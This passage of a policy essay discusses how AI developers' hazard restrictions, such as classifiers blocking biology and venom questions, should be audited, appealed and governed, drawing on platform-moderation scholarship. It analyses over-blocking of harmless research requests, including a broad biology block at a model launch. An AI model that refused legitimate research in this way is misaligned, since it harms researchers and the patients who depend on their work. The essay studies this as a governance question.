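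Douek would therefore have companies publish annual plans for enforcing their rules, submit to audits, and separate the staff who enforce the rules from those with other incentives, such as lobbyists and growth teams. An AI developer would then keep its sales team out of decisions about how much biology to block, and keep people who worry about competitors out of decisions about restrictions like the one on AI research in Fable 5.

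Kate Klonick disagreed in a reply, *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*. She argues that scholars had described moderation as a complex system for years, and that individual appeals are part of that system. She thinks Douek 
puts at risk user protections that scholars and advocates fought hard to win by presenting systems thinking and individual appeals as rivals. Ari Waldman reviewed a draft of Douek's article favourably for the legal journal Jotwell, but warned that companies could turn audits and impact assessments into a performance too.

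Even with these objections, the argument fits hazard restrictions better than it fits most disputes about speech. A dispute over a post often depends on details of that post, such as whether a joke is a threat. A blocked question about venom usually raises the same issue as thousands of others, because one classifier applies the same rule and safety margin to all of them. In the earlier hypothetical example, appeals released about 1,800 harmless requests. A classifier that blocked 85% fewer harmless requests would have avoided blocking about 170,000, and no one would have had to appeal.

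Reviewing the system is also safer than reviewing each complaint, because an auditor can recommend a narrower rule without releasing any blocked answers and needs to see the secret evidence only once.

Douek thinks a platform's tolerance for error should change with the risk. Facebook enforced its rules more strictly before some elections and accepted that it would remove more harmless posts. Anthropic similarly blocked almost all biology when it launched Fable 5 and narrowed the block two months later. Douek adds that outsiders need data to check whether these stricter periods are justified. Hazard restrictions fit this part of the theory less well, because an auditor can estimate how many harmless questions a classifier blocks, but successful attacks are too rare to show how many dangerous answers get through.

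An average can also hide a serious problem. Suppose a service receives 1 million harmless biology questions, including 2,000 from venom researchers. If the classifier blocks half of the venom questions and 0.2% of the others, it mistakenly blocks only 0.3% overall. An auditor might be satisfied with that figure unless complaints from venom researchers drew attention to their subject. Individual complaints therefore help a systems review even when the developer doesn't reverse the blocks.

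Bans and exemptions still need individual review, because they depend on facts about one person. An audit of average accuracy would not have restored the account of the recruiter whose résumés mentioned hacking.

### Who gets to complain?

A right to complain helps only people who know that a decision affects them. Even on platforms, complaints come mostly from one side. Douek told Hendrix that in one quarter, appeals to the Oversight Board from people whose own Facebook posts had been removed outnumbered appeals to take down someone else's post by 20 to 1. People care more about their own posts, so the ratio doesn't show that Facebook was 20 times worse at removing posts than at leaving them up.

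But people who want a platform to remove content can at least take part in the process. Someone who reports a threatening post can see that it's still there and appeal, and the Digital Services Act gives people who report illegal content a right to complain if the platform does nothing. AI conversations are private, so if a model gives an attacker a useful answer, his future victims won't see it or know that they are in danger.

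| Who is affected | Do they know it? | How can they object? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone whose post a platform removed | Usually | Appeal |
| Someone who reported a post that stayed up | Usually | Appeal, on many platforms |
| A researcher whose AI request was blocked | Yes, if the developer tells her | Feedback, or an application for an exemption |
| People whom an attacker might harm | No | None |
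| Patients who would benefit from the blocked research | No | None |

A review body that heard only from blocked users wouldn't necessarily make the developer's rules too loose. A developer gets most of the blame for an attack that its model made possible and almost none for a drug that nobody developed, so its incentives may push it to block too much. The patients who need that drug are as scattered and hard to identify as the people an attacker might kill, and the pharmacologist represents their interests only incidentally.

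Most people in both groups also live outside the developer's country. An American who dislikes Anthropic's rules can ask her representative in Congress to change the law, but a Kenyan can't. If a pandemic harmed every country in proportion to its population, about 96% of the damage would fall outside the United States, and a US regulator that counted only American losses would ignore it. The regulator would also ignore the benefits of new medicines to foreign patients, but it would count an American developer's revenue in full.

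Companies' own advisers don't necessarily correct this. Carozza and Nossel point out that OpenAI offered its products in more than 150 countries, but everyone on its mental health council except one Briton came from North America.

### Could anyone speak for the absent?

Many US states have a public advocate who represents households when an electricity company asks to raise its prices. Each household has too little at stake to hire a lawyer, though together they may stand to lose millions of dollars. A review body for hazard restrictions could likewise have a safety advocate to argue for the people a rule protects. The advocate should be able to see the developer's unpublished tests and challenge a rule as too permissive, as well as respond when a researcher calls it too strict.

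A safety advocate has no client who can say "that's cautious enough", so she might oppose every release. The panel should therefore make the decision. It could also appoint someone to represent the patients who would benefit from research, since an individual scientist may not know or care about them. For an ordinary misclassification, such as the recruiter's, neither advocate would be worth the delay.

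Members from many countries would also help the panel take account of local conditions, as the Oversight Board argues its own varied membership does. A virologist from Nairobi might know that a blocked question concerns a disease that is common in Kenya and rare in California. Her presence would improve the panel's judgement, but it wouldn't mean that Kenyans had consented to the rule, because nobody in Kenya chose her to represent them.

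Abiri proposes public authorship to solve the problem of consent. An institution that people already accept as speaking for them, such as a legislature or a regulator, would publicly adopt the rules for a model, explain them and revise them regularly. Public authorship gives the rules a much better claim to authority than fair appeals do, because citizens can replace the lawmakers who wrote them. Abiri doubts that people everywhere would accept one set of rules, and suggests a common base with local additions.

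Local additions work well enough for speech, because a platform can hide a post in Germany and leave it up in Brazil. But if one country allowed a model to explain how to make a virus more dangerous, an attacker there could use the answer anywhere, and someone abroad could pretend to be in that country to get it. The most permissive country would in effect set the level of risk for all the others. Countries could safely choose the language of notices and the evidence that proves someone is a scientist, and they could add restrictions stricter than the common rule. The minimum standard for the most dangerous subjects would have to be international, and no institution has the authority to set it for the whole world.

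Developers could start open consultation without waiting for such an institution. US agencies generally publish a proposed rule, invite comments from anyone and respond to the important ones before the rule takes effect. Anthropic took comments from selected experts when it rewrote its biology rules in August. It could publish a subject-level summary of the next major change and let anyone respond. The developer would consider the arguments in the comments instead of counting them as votes, so it wouldn't need the impossibly high turnout Facebook required for its user votes, and 10,000 copies of the same message would count as one argument.

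A dangerous new capability may not leave time for this. The developer could then impose the restriction first, publish its general reasons within a week, and answer the main objections within 90 days. If the developer misses the deadline, an outside panel could take over the review. The restriction shouldn't lapse automatically, because the public would then bear the risk of the developer's delay.

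### The case for the developer's discretion

A defender of Anthropic could reject much of this discussion by comparing the company to a chemist who refuses to tell a stranger how to make a nerve agent. The chemist isn't governing the stranger and doesn't owe him a hearing. Anthropic built the model and likewise has no duty to help with every request. The pharmacologist is still free to read, experiment, ask a colleague or use another company's model.

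There are also practical reasons to leave the decision to the developer. The developer can change a classifier within hours of discovering a new way around it, while a public body might need months. It knows its model's abilities and sees patterns across millions of conversations. It may also have to pay if something goes wrong. Carozza and Nossel report that legal experts largely agree that chatbots won't share the US legal shield that generally protects social media companies from liability for users' posts. A reviewer who ordered the release of an answer might bear none of the cost of a mistake. Finally, the possible harm is so large and permanent that caution should usually prevail when experts disagree.

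These are good arguments, and together they justify letting a developer act first. Platforms have similar advantages in speed and knowledge, and Douek expects them to remain the frontline decision-makers on speech for the foreseeable future. American law may also prevent the government from making every choice itself. Douek thinks the US government could not constitutionally tell a platform which error rate to accept. AI developers may be able to make a similar argument, since the chatbot company Character.AI has already invoked the First Amendment in court.

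But none of these arguments justifies exempting a developer's decisions from review. The comparison with the chemist weakens as research depends more on a few companies' models, particularly if they all restrict the same subjects. When a developer has to act quickly, its decision can be reviewed afterwards. Expertise helps a developer estimate how likely an attack is, but it gives biologists and engineers no special authority over how much medical research the public should give up to avoid one.

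Legal responsibility is also an unreliable guide to the public interest, because it creates two opposing biases that can't be expected to cancel out. A company can be sued for an attack but not for a cure that nobody found, which encourages it to block too much. But it can't lose more than it owns, which encourages it to block too little. If a company worth $1 trillion caused a $10 trillion disaster, other people would bear at least nine-tenths of the loss.

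The size of the possible harm is the best argument for a cautious rule, but it does little to justify letting a private company write that rule alone. Governments don't usually let the owner of a nuclear power station decide how much radiation its neighbours should risk. Until public authorities set a comparable limit for AI, developers have to choose one themselves, because answering every question would also be a choice about how much risk to accept. Fair procedure can make that choice less arbitrary and easier to correct, but it doesn't give a developer the right to keep making it once a public body can take over.
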